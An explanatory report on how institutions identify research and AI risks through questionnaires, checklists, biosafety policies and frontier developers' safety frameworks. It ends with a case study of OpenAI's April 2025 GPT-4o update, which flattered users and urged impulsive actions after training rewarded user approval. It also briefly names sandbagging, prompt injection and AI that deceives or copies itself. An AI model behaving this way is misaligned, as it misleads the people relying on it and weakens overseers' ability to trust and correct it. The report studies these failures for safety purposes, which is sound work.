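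The 2026 policy requires more at the start: investigators must state in writing whether their work meets either definition, after considering risks that are "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." These words are prompts, like the categories on the energy wheel, but the policy does not explain them. A biologist may not know what to write under some of them, such as "epistemic".

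An official at the institution certifies every application. If the investigator thinks the work might qualify, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise helps write a first analysis of risks and benefits before the proposal is submitted. If the agency is interested, the committee and the investigator prepare a full assessment and a plan to change the experiment so that it involves no dangerous gain-of-function research. A single independent body that serves all federal agencies then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. The committee checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan.

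Most proposals never get that far, because the investigator answers "No". The new body may randomly audit up to 25% of these negative answers each year. This could provide an outside check on forms that report no problem, which Ontario's self-reported surgical checklists lacked. A large enough random sample would also show roughly how often investigators overlook something that the auditors recognise. The body's public annual report must cover its recommendations, but the policy does not require it to publish the audit findings.

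Researchers whose project unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report it, they and their institution can lose their current funding and their eligibility for future funding for up to five years. These penalties give researchers a strong reason to look carefully, but also a reason to avoid the subject altogether. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told the same journalist that she thinks the policy is intended to discourage all research connected with infectious diseases.

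### The projects that NIH paused

After the executive order, NIH's *Implementation Update* of May 2025 told grant holders to check their projects for potential dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH staff also searched, which led to a dispute about what they had been asked to do.

OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's account, in which staff at its infectious disease institute identified projects that could meet the definition, then "inappropriately" decided which ones did and shortened the list. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, cites a Washington Post report that he overrode the agency's experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they had considered safe.

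The two accounts are compatible. Memoli wanted risk identification, a list of everything that might qualify, and the staff had gone on to risk evaluation. Keeping these steps apart is sensible, because someone who evaluates too early may drop a hazard before anyone else has seen it. But identification is supposed to have little consequence, and here any project on the list lost its funding until further notice, so the staff had good reason to be selective.

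An agent list also meant that tuberculosis researchers could usually stop at the question about agents, because the bacterium was not among the 15 agents in the earlier policies and the 2024 policy excluded it from Category 1 by name. Without a list, they have to consider every outcome. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new policy, 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 were still on hold, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

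Treatment Action Group's *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* counts at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and mentions a letter in which Memoli flagged another 172 awards, on various subjects, for possible suspension. These numbers show how widely officials searched but not how many of the projects were dangerous, because nobody has published an independent review of these projects or of those that officials passed over.

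As of late 2026, the July policy applies and has replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 90 days (until 18 October) to create the independent body and 120 days (until 17 November) to publish guidance. Flagged projects stay paused until both are in place, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed them as paused in September. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees.

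### How far reviewers agree

All these policies assume that qualified people will reach similar conclusions about the same project. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer tested this with 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025). They used four real projects from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. None involved a listed agent, so neither the 2014 nor the 2024 policy would have required a review. Each participant read a short file on a project, answered questions adapted from the government's guide and rated the overall risk from 1 to 5.

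The experts varied as much as the students did. For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two experts assessing the same project agreed, on average, on only five of eight possible precautions, such as extra training or closer monitoring. The experts' estimates of how much current research in synthetic biology could be of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

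One of the projects was an attempt to make a fungus better at killing cockroaches. iGEM had come to regard it as a near miss and tightened its rules afterwards. The experts, who did not know this, gave it an average rating of 1.6 out of 5, and none of them wanted to stop it. Either iGEM overreacted or the experts missed something, but the study cannot show which, because there is no agreed right answer to compare the ratings with.

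Students rated each project once after reading about it and again after working through the form, and on average their ratings did not change. The comparison covered only the overall score, so the form may still have helped them notice particular hazards. But if it does not change overall ratings, it is unlikely to change many decisions.

Greene and colleagues also estimated how likely a committee of five would be to include nobody who wanted to stop a given project. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project on insects that carry protective viruses to crops wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts would stop it, the chance that a randomly chosen committee includes none of them is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. For a project on making the drug psilocybin, which one of eight experts wanted to stop, the chance is 51%. These estimates rest on eight people per project. Unlike real committees,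 the participants could not discuss a project or question the scientists. The study also deliberately used borderline cases, and experts would probably agree more on projects that were plainly safe or plainly dangerous.

Some of the disagreement looks easy to fix. Students rated the psilocybin project 3.5 on average and experts 1.8, perhaps because the groups disagreed about whether illegal drugs counted as a dual-use problem. A sentence in the instructions would settle whether they do. Greene and colleagues also want reviewers to write down what could be harmed and how, because colleagues can't challenge a reviewer's reasoning if they see only a score.

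Institutions differ in whether they review projects like these. When Gillum and colleagues surveyed American biosafety staff in spring 2024, 134 of the 300 who answered the question said their workplace reviewed experiments that the 2014 policy did not cover. The share was 20% among people who were their institution's only biosafety specialist and 56% among those in teams of five or more. Larger teams tend to work where there is more high-risk research, so team size may not explain the difference. About one respondent in eight did not know whether their workplace did any research covered by the policy. On average, respondents rated the policy's effectiveness at reducing risk at 2.8 out of 5.

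### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, so it is an unprecedented hazard in the strict sense.

Chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some synthetic biologists hoped to eventually build a whole mirror cell. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had shared that hope, published a warning against it. The group included synthetic biologists, immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists. Several had doubted the danger at first but changed their minds after combining knowledge from their different fields. Immune systems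 recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and might respond poorly to mirror bacteria, whose natural enemies might also be unable to attack them. The group could not rule out lethal infections in people, animals and plants across many ecosystems. They thought that mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and that nobody should create them unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

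A mirror version of a harmless bacterium is not on the 15-agent list, so an investigator would have answered "No" and gone no further.

The 2024 policy, published seven months before the warning, might have covered mirror bacteria in two ways. Institutions had to assess any new, unclassified agent, which came under Category 1 if it needed a high-security laboratory. Category 2 covered the creation of new pathogens with pandemic potential. Both routes depended on somebody already suspecting that a mirror bacterium could be dangerous. Before 2024, some of the people best qualified to answer were working towards a mirror cell and saw no great danger in it, so they could have honestly written that a catastrophe was not "reasonably anticipated". Timing would also have been a problem, because early projects would have involved mirror molecules and no pathogen. The policy encouraged scientists to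 stay vigilant about research outside its lists, but this was little help to an investigator who knew synthetic biology but not immunology.

The broader criteria could cover the hazard, but specialists from several fields had to study one question together at length to find it. Adding it to the rules was then simple. Although the government had moved from lists to general criteria, it named this hazard in a footnote to the 2026 policy, which states that enhancing the harmful consequences of an agent "includes creation of mirror organisms".

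Scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage, 虎嗅网 reports. One objection is that the danger is remote and theoretical, while restrictions could hold up useful work on mirror molecules now. The group answered that it wanted to stop only the organisms, and that a line of research is easier to give up before careers and companies depend on it. This is persuasive for finished drugs but less so for the tools, because some methods that would make mirror molecules cheaper could also bring a mirror cell closer, and someone has to decide where to stop.

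Other critics doubt that mirror bacteria could survive outside a laboratory, since most of the food available to them would have the wrong handedness. In earlier discussions, people had often considered this a built-in safeguard. The group replied that some nutrients have no handedness and might be enough. Nobody knows how well such a bacterium would grow, and the most direct way to find out would be to make one. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty without making the bacterium by studying how immune systems respond to separate, non-living mirror molecules.

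The footnote does not specify how early a step towards a mirror organism counts as creating one, so investigators will have to judge for themselves. It also applies only to federal funding, so an American laboratory that takes no federal money does not have to answer the questions. No government had passed a law against the research by September 2026.

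## Questionnaires for AI researchers and public agencies

AI researchers also answer questions about the harm their work could do, usually with less funding at stake than a biologist applying for a federal grant. The best-documented case is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the leading AI conferences. In 2020 its organisers required every paper to include an open-ended statement about the work's effects on society. A year later they replaced the statement with a checklist, so the field has tried both open and closed questions.

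### The open statements of 2020

The organisers asked authors for a statement on the ethical aspects of their work and its future consequences for society, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, so authors could write as much as they liked. They received little official guidance, and those whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 published papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. This difference is reasonable, since the uses of a new proof are harder to foresee than those of a medical tool.

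The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The statement covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. By contrast, in a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and only 16% of respondents had sought outside help.

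In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted them by subject, allowing more than one subject per statement.

| Subject | Share of statements that discussed it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
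| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Misinformation and other effects on the media | 6% |

These figures include benefits as well as harms. Efficiency, the most common subject, appeared mainly as an advantage, and authors who mentioned privacy might be claiming to protect it. Some authors described only benefits, while others stated that their work could do no harm. Others discussed what their method would do for other researchers but not how it would affect society. One team described the benefits of its work, then added at the end that any method of this kind could have military uses and that theirs was "no exception".

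Ashurst and colleagues found the same imbalance by counting words. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They call this a crude measure, because an author can describe a benefit, such as a method that could help hospitals, without using any of the counted words.

Many statements were also too vague for a reader to learn whom to protect from harm, or how soon. Only 10% indicated when the effects might occur, usually just as "immediate" or "long-term". About 64% mentioned who might be affected, though sometimes only by naming a field such as healthcare.

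Neither study measured coverage, because nobody had a separate list of the harms each paper could cause. If 6% of statements mentioned jobs, the other 94% were not necessarily incomplete, since many of those papers may have had no effect on employment. The results show which subjects came to mind, and privacy and bias were already familiar topics in the field.

The question also came late in the research. Nanayakkara and colleagues think authors mostly wrote their statements when their work was almost finished, partly because the conference announced the requirement when many projects were well advanced. By then, a researcher who noticed a hazard could warn readers but could not easily switch to a different project.

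### Why NeurIPS changed to a checklist

The organisers of the next conference explained the change in a blog post, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The organisers wanted to place "minimal burden" on authors and to make them think about these matters earlier. They put the checklist into the paper template so that authors would see the questions before the last day.

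The checklist mostly covered matters such as whether readers could reproduce the results, but it also included a question about harm: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable. The organisers suggested subjects to consider, including disinformation, surveillance, fairness, security and the environmental impact of training large models. Authors in 2020 had largely lacked such prompts.

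The closed question is easier to answer, but it is about the paper rather than the research. An author who mentions one minor harm can truthfully answer "yes" while leaving out a serious one. The surgical checklist has a similar weakness, because a tick records that a discussion took place but not what anyone said.

To encourage honest answers, the organisers told authors that a "no" would not be grounds for rejection, and they planned to tell reviewers to reward authors who were frank about possible harms. But the discussion of harms now counted towards the page limit. The organisers raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room, but nothing stopped authors from filling the extra page with more results, as Ashurst and colleagues point out. Ashurst and colleagues also expected the new arrangement to be harder to study, because authors no longer had to put the discussion in a separate,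 labelled section.

### Recent checklist answers

The NeurIPS checklist rules have since become stricter. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper about AI email assistants, reproduces the current instructions. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before reviewers see them. Authors have to justify every answer in one or two sentences, even "not applicable", whereas in 2021 the justification was optional. The completed checklist now appears with the published paper. Previously, authors could leave it out if their paper was accepted.

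A required justification can still be nearly empty. Authors now have to say whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. *TGRL* (2026), on a training method for language models, answers "Yes" with the justification that the paper "discusses societal impacts of the proposed method", which only restates the question. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" and explains that it briefly covers a benefit but no negative effects. The "No" is more useful to a reviewer because it identifies exactly what is missing. Two papers are too few to show which kind of answer is more common.

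The best large-scale evidence comes from the neighbouring field of computational linguistics, which studies how computers process language. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has a checklist partly based on the one from NeurIPS. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed all 23 answers from each of 3,214 papers accepted at a 2025 conference. In the main part of the conference, 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social effects of their work. When authors answered "no" to a question, 44.9% of their justifications were poor, often because they were very short or blank.

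Jinnath and Zhao think that no author should dismiss these risks. That seems too strict, because some studies of grammar probably have no harmful use worth discussing, and an author forced to name one might invent it. Contradictions between a main question and its follow-ups are harder to excuse. They appeared in about 6% of checklists, which the researchers had evidently not read through. For example, somebody would deny using human participants and then report how they were paid.

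Authors also have a reason to answer "yes". An earlier study of 10,405 submissions, which Jinnath and Zhao describe, found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Better papers may do more of what the checklist recommends, so the answers may not have influenced reviewers. But an author who hears of the result has little incentive to admit a gap. Some authors in that study gave the same answer to every question.

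The ACL figures cannot show whether NeurIPS was right to abandon the open statement. The 53% who dismissed risks in 2025 and the 10% who opted out in 2020 worked in different fields, answered different questions and were counted under different definitions of refusal. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar authors to one form or the other and have independent experts list each paper's harms.

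Jinnath and Zhao suggest a minimum word count for justifications. This would prevent blank answers, but the 2020 statements show that an author can write a whole paragraph without mentioning a harm. Software could check the answers instead. At NeurIPS 2024, authors volunteered 234 papers for a trial of an AI assistant that compared their checklist answers with their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 70% of authors who answered a survey found the assistant useful, though the most common complaints were that it was inaccurate or too strict. The assistant could detect that a promised discussion was missing, but the trial did not test whether it could find a harm that the authors had overlooked.

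### The x-risk sheet

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a more demanding questionnaire with a narrower purpose. This "x-risk sheet" is for researchers whose work is meant to reduce existential risk, or x-risk. An existential risk is one that could permanently limit humanity's long-term potential, such as people losing control of a very powerful AI system. The sheet has seven open questions and eight tick-box questions.

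The first group concerns how the research might help. Authors name the hazards it would reduce and describe a future in which it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They tick a box if the approach depends heavily on human reliability, or if using it would mean giving up a lot of performance. The second group concerns side effects. Research intended to make AI safer may also make it more capable, which could make the danger arrive sooner, so authors have to give "a way in which this hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks".

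That last question is the most likely to reveal a hazard in the research itself. Authors can't answer "no" because they have to suggest at least one way their work could backfire. A pre-mortem similarly requires people to suggest how their plan could fail.

The boxes are less reliable, and the instructions warn that "individual question responses do not decisively imply relevance or irrelevance" to reducing existential risk. One example is research on anomaly detection, which aims to notice when an AI system behaves unusually. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it could help reveal misuse or deception. But one of the boxes is for work that improves general abilities, including classification, and an anomaly detector is a kind of classifier, so an author who read this literally would tick the box. A reviewer who treated the tick as decisive might then reject a useful safety method, even though the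 open answers could show how limited the side effect was.

The guidance lists many hazards as prompts, including AI systems that deceive people, seek power or make backup copies of themselves. These prompts cover more than past accidents, but a researcher using the sheet could still miss a danger that nobody had described.

There is little evidence that the sheet has been used. Hendrycks and Mazeika supply five completed sheets, all for papers that they believe reduce existential risk. These examples show how to fill in the sheet, but not whether an author with no special interest in existential risk would bother to do so or would learn anything from it. The sheet also suits safety research much better than the ordinary AI research that makes up most of the field, because its first question is how the work is "intended to reduce existential risks".

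### Canada's scored assessment

Public agencies usually need to assess AI systems they want to use, and many governments have written questionnaires for this. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risks, nine of them from government agencies. They considered the frameworks' effectiveness unclear.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments complete before they use software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. Departments have to publish the results. The questions include whether the people affected are vulnerable, whether anyone can explain the software's output, and how easily the department could reverse a wrong decision.

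Each answer to a risk question adds points to a raw impact score. Precautions, such as consulting outside experts or checking the data for bias, earn points towards a separate mitigation score. Under the rules in force in 2025, a department that earned at least 80% of the available mitigation points could deduct 15% from its raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determined the impact level. Level I went up to 25%, level II to 50%, level III to 75% and level IV to 100%.

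In this invented example, a department plans to use software to sort applications for a disability benefit. The risk questions are worth 200 points in total and the mitigation questions 50, which differ from the real totals to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about the project and the applicants | | 24 points |
| Answers about the software and its data | | 40 points |
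| Answers about the decisions and their effects | | 44 points |
| Raw impact score | 24 + 40 + 44 = 108, out of 200 | 54%, which would be level III |
| Mitigation score | 41 out of 50 | 82%, enough for the deduction |
| Final score | 108 × 0.85 = 91.8, out of 200 | 46%, which is level II |

If the department had earned 39 mitigation points instead of 41, its mitigation score would have been 78%, and it would have received no deduction and stayed at level III. The directive that introduced the tool in 2019 allowed software at levels I and II to make decisions without direct human involvement, but required a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV. Two points for precautions could therefore determine whether an official looked at each disabled applicant's case.

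The deduction lowers a system by at most one level, and only if its raw score is near the bottom of a band. A raw score of 54% drops from level III to level II, but one of 65% drops only to about 55% and stays at level III.

A single total makes it easier to decide how much oversight a system needs, but it can hide the reason for concern. Precautions lower the total by the same amount whether or not they address the system's main hazard. A department might have consulted widely and documented its data well, yet have no quick way to restore a benefit it wrongly refused. A system may also be rated low because the form omits a relevant risk.

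Xia and colleagues classed the 2022 version as covering planning, design and testing, but not deployment or monitoring. Some hazards appear only after launch, for instance if officials gradually stop checking the software's recommendations. Applicants and journalists can help spot these hazards by comparing the department's published answers with what happens in practice, if the department keeps the answers up to date.

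### The EU's questionnaire on fundamental rights

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes a less numerical approach. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private firms, such as those that assess people's credit, to assess how certain high-risk AI systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups it could affect. They must also describe the specific harms those groups could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if those harms occur.

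These are open questions with a few prompts, so the results will depend heavily on who answers. A benefits office may know its applicants well but have little idea how the software could fail. The Act tells the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to write a template questionnaire that is meant to simplify the task. As of December 2026 the duty does not yet apply, so there is no record of what organisations find when they have to comply.

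Dutch agencies have had their own questionnaire for longer, a fundamental-rights assessment for algorithms that the interior ministry published in March 2022. Xia and colleagues classed it as covering every stage of a system's life, unlike Canada's questionnaire.

### Separate questions for separate stages

One person can rarely answer every question about an AI system. A manager at a benefits office knows who will use it, while a data scientist may know how the model behaves. Perhaps neither knows what was in the training data, because an outside company built the model. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, a paper from IBM, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) propose a separate questionnaire for each stage, to be answered by the people who know that stage best. The design is for organisations that build on a foundation model (a general-purpose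 AI model), not for developers deciding whether to release one.

The team began with five risks from an existing IBM catalogue: false statements, toxic output, personal information in the data, breaches of the model's terms of use, and prompt injection, in which somebody writes input that makes the model misbehave. Five AI risk researchers, one of them an author of the paper, then wrote down the conditions under which each risk could arise, 14 in all, and the team turned these into questions.

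The paper's example is a chatbot that answers tourists' questions at a visitor centre. The project owner fills in the first questionnaire before anyone has chosen a model. Three of its questions are whether people will provide input, whether any of them could be malicious outsiders, and whether these outsiders could see the model's replies. For a public chatbot the answer to all three is yes, so the questionnaire flags prompt injection as a potential risk.

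A data scientist completes the second questionnaire after choosing a model. This involves looking up whether the model's developer searched the training data for abusive content, found any and removed it. This information is often missing from the documents. Piorkowski and colleagues recommend flagging the risk then too, since nobody has evidence that the data are clean, but leave the final choice to the organisation. The third questionnaire covers whether the model's terms of use permit the planned chatbot.

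Flagging missing information is a sensible rule that many forms lack, but it would not catch wrong information, such as the decomposition temperature that Optima Belle relied on.

Many of the questions come with explanations, such as a note that human input includes stored text written by users. These notes help people who might not realise that a question applies to them, like the printer who does not think of cleaning fluid as a dangerous substance. The questionnaires also include open questions about the system's purpose and who it could affect. The answers help reviewers decide whether a risk flagged by another question matters. False statements, for example, are a serious problem in a contract summary but may not matter to someone looking for story ideas.

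Piorkowski and colleagues designed this method around only five risks, and their worked example covers three of them. They report no trial in which project owners and data scientists filled in the forms. It is unclear how well the method would scale, because a catalogue with dozens of risks could lead to hundreds of questions. They exclude effects on jobs, communities and the environment, which are difficult to trace to one part of a system. An organisation that used only these questionnaires would miss these kinds of harm, which few NeurIPS authors mentioned.

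### AI agents that propose risks

All these questionnaires depend on somebody thinking of the right questions. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) of Nokia Bell Labs tried using AI to widen the search. They had language models play people with a stake in an AI companion chatbot, starting with five roles such as developer and regulator. The model playing each role suggested other people who would be affected, and the models playing those people suggested more, which added roles such as parent and clinical pharmacist. The models then proposed risks and passed them along a network.

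In the most successful version, agents with related roles formed close groups with a few links between the groups. The researchers gave priority to risks from agents that connected otherwise separate groups. They compared the results with those of a single language model, and with those of several agents that had roles but no network.

The researchers used 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had suggested in earlier workshops as a benchmark. Five outside experts rated novelty from 1 (obvious) to 3 (imaginative), and the researchers converted the ratings to a five-point scale. The networked agents scored 3.48, the agents without a network 2.98 and the single model 2.32.

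These scores do not measure how many new hazards the agents found, because the comparison included only risks that matched one the 45 practitioners had already raised. The most novel idea in the published example came from the "parent", who worried that users would rely on the chatbot too much and neglect their relationships with people. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had described this harm.

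The AI systems also seem to have missed many of the risks that practitioners identified. Only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks, or 44%, matched a suggestion from the systems. Some of the others may have gone unmatched because of differences in wording, as happened when researchers compared hospital teams. Even so, an organisation that replaced its workshop with these agents would probably miss many risks its own staff could have named.

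The network itself may matter less than the paper's title suggests. The score of 3.48 was the highest of 28 versions, so part of the lead could be luck. The same kind of network with only the five original roles scored 2.36 for novelty, hardly better than the single model. A network with the extra roles but random connections scored 3.22. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from including more points of view, which fits the evidence from hospitals that the choice of participants matters a great deal.

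A second experiment tested whether the agents' ideas helped people. It involved 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. Five teams received a list of risks from the practitioners and six received a list of the same length from the agents. The teams then worked out what each risk might lead to, and what might follow from that.

| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Agents' list |
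|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second step | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third step | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the agents' list named more harms, especially economic, social and environmental ones, while the others named slightly more problems with privacy and security. The researchers counted and categorised the risks, but nobody judged whether the extra ones were plausible or useful, and a longer chain of consequences can easily become speculation. Research on prospective hindsight had the same gap. With so few teams, a couple of talkative groups could have accounted for much of the difference. Because every team started with a list, the experiment cannot show whether either list was better than no list.

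Zhou and colleagues recommend running the agents before a workshop to give participants a starting point and to suggest whom to invite. They warn organisations not to present the output to regulators as evidence from real users. Their results support inviting real people as well, since a simulated pharmacist can suggest that a chatbot might misread medication instructions, but a real one may know which instructions patients already get wrong.

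## Risk lists and release reviews at frontier AI developers

Questionnaires for individual researchers usually cover one paper or project. A company about to release a general-purpose AI model has to consider everything users might do with it, which is too much to test. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, therefore choose a short list of severe risks and check each new model against it. They publish these lists in policies that most of them call safety frameworks.

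### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each had a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

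The 2025 version also set five criteria that a capability had to meet before OpenAI would track it.

| Criterion | Question | What it tends to keep off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Can anyone describe how the capability would lead to severe harm? | Vague worries |
| Measurable | Can a test show how close a model is to causing the harm? | Hazards that nobody knows how to test for |
| Severe | Could it kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars? | Smaller harms |
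| Net new | Was the harm out of reach with the tools people had before frontier AI? | Dangers that already existed |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Would people suffer the harm at once, or be unable to undo it? | Slow harms that somebody could still correct |

OpenAI put capabilities that could cause severe harm but did not meet all five criteria into a second group, called research categories, while it worked on ways to understand and measure them. One was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A new risk could reach the main list once someone had described how it would cause harm and built a test for it.

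Google DeepMind instead starts by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. The two companies have reached different conclusions about the same hazard. OpenAI tracked persuasion from 2023 but stopped tracking it in April 2025, leaving it to rules on how people may use its models and how the models should behave. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list, after researching how to measure it.

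Laws can also add a risk to a developer's list. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. Its risk categories include harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and that senior staff such as the chief information security officer can propose changes.

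OpenAI kept using its older framework while rewriting it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model, Astra, Critical for the first time, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced the rewrite two weeks earlier because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

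### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a hazard missing from a developer's release checks is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release.

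| Check | What it covered | Outcome for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| A/B test | Whether a small group of users preferred the new version | Users seemed to like it |
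| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in practice | Some testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off" |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk internally for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Nobody had told the expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

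OpenAI then had to weigh good scores against a few people's unease. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

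### Why users' approval could not reveal the problem

During this kind of training, a model writes answers, each answer is scored, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, and the April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

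In this invented example, the score has only two parts, each from 0 to 1. The main signal rewards accurate and sensible answers, and the other rewards answers that users like. Somebody asks whether to quit a job on the spot after an argument.

| Answer | Main signal | Users' approval | Total with weights of 90% and 10% | Total with weights of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests waiting a day | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
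| Praises the user's courage | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Training favours the cautious answer with the first set of weights and the flattering answer with the second. It switches once users' approval counts for more than a third of the total. If OpenAI then ran an A/B test, users would prefer the flattering model, so the fault would look like an improvement.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the training. The two groups at the warfarin clinic had a similar problem when they worked from the same diagram. The expert testers used their own judgement, so their unease deserved more weight than it seemed to when compared with a large set of good results.

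Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would then be uneasy about 23% of all updates (4% faulty and 19% sound), so their unease should raise OpenAI's estimate of the chance of a serious fault from 5% to about 17% (4/23). A good A/B result would not lower that estimate much if users tend to like the fault.

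The inputs are guesses, but 17% would easily justify a few days of investigation. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, so at these rates it would have delayed roughly one of them.

### Known behaviour, changing use

Sycophancy was an unlisted hazard. Researchers at Anthropic had shown in 2023 that leading AI assistants were sycophantic and that human ratings could encourage this. OpenAI's staff also knew about the problem, but the way people used ChatGPT had changed. OpenAI wrote that people were asking it for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. Flattery that does little damage in an answer about a poem could be dangerous in one about stopping medication. Operating data at the Fawley refinery had shown the same kind of change in use.

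Sycophancy would probably not have qualified for the Preparedness Framework. It was measurable, but few people in April 2025 expected it to kill thousands, and OpenAI could withdraw the model within days. Leaving it off the list of catastrophic risks was defensible, but OpenAI should have included it in the ordinary release tests.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It would also treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. For some updates, volunteers would try the model before release and give feedback. OpenAI also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected only subtle effects.

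The new test covers the hazard that OpenAI missed. Taking testers' impressions seriously, as OpenAI promised, could help catch faults that nobody has named yet, but the company did not specify how many testers had to object or who would decide. This account is OpenAI's own, published four days after the rollback began, and its explanation of how the training went wrong was an early assessment.

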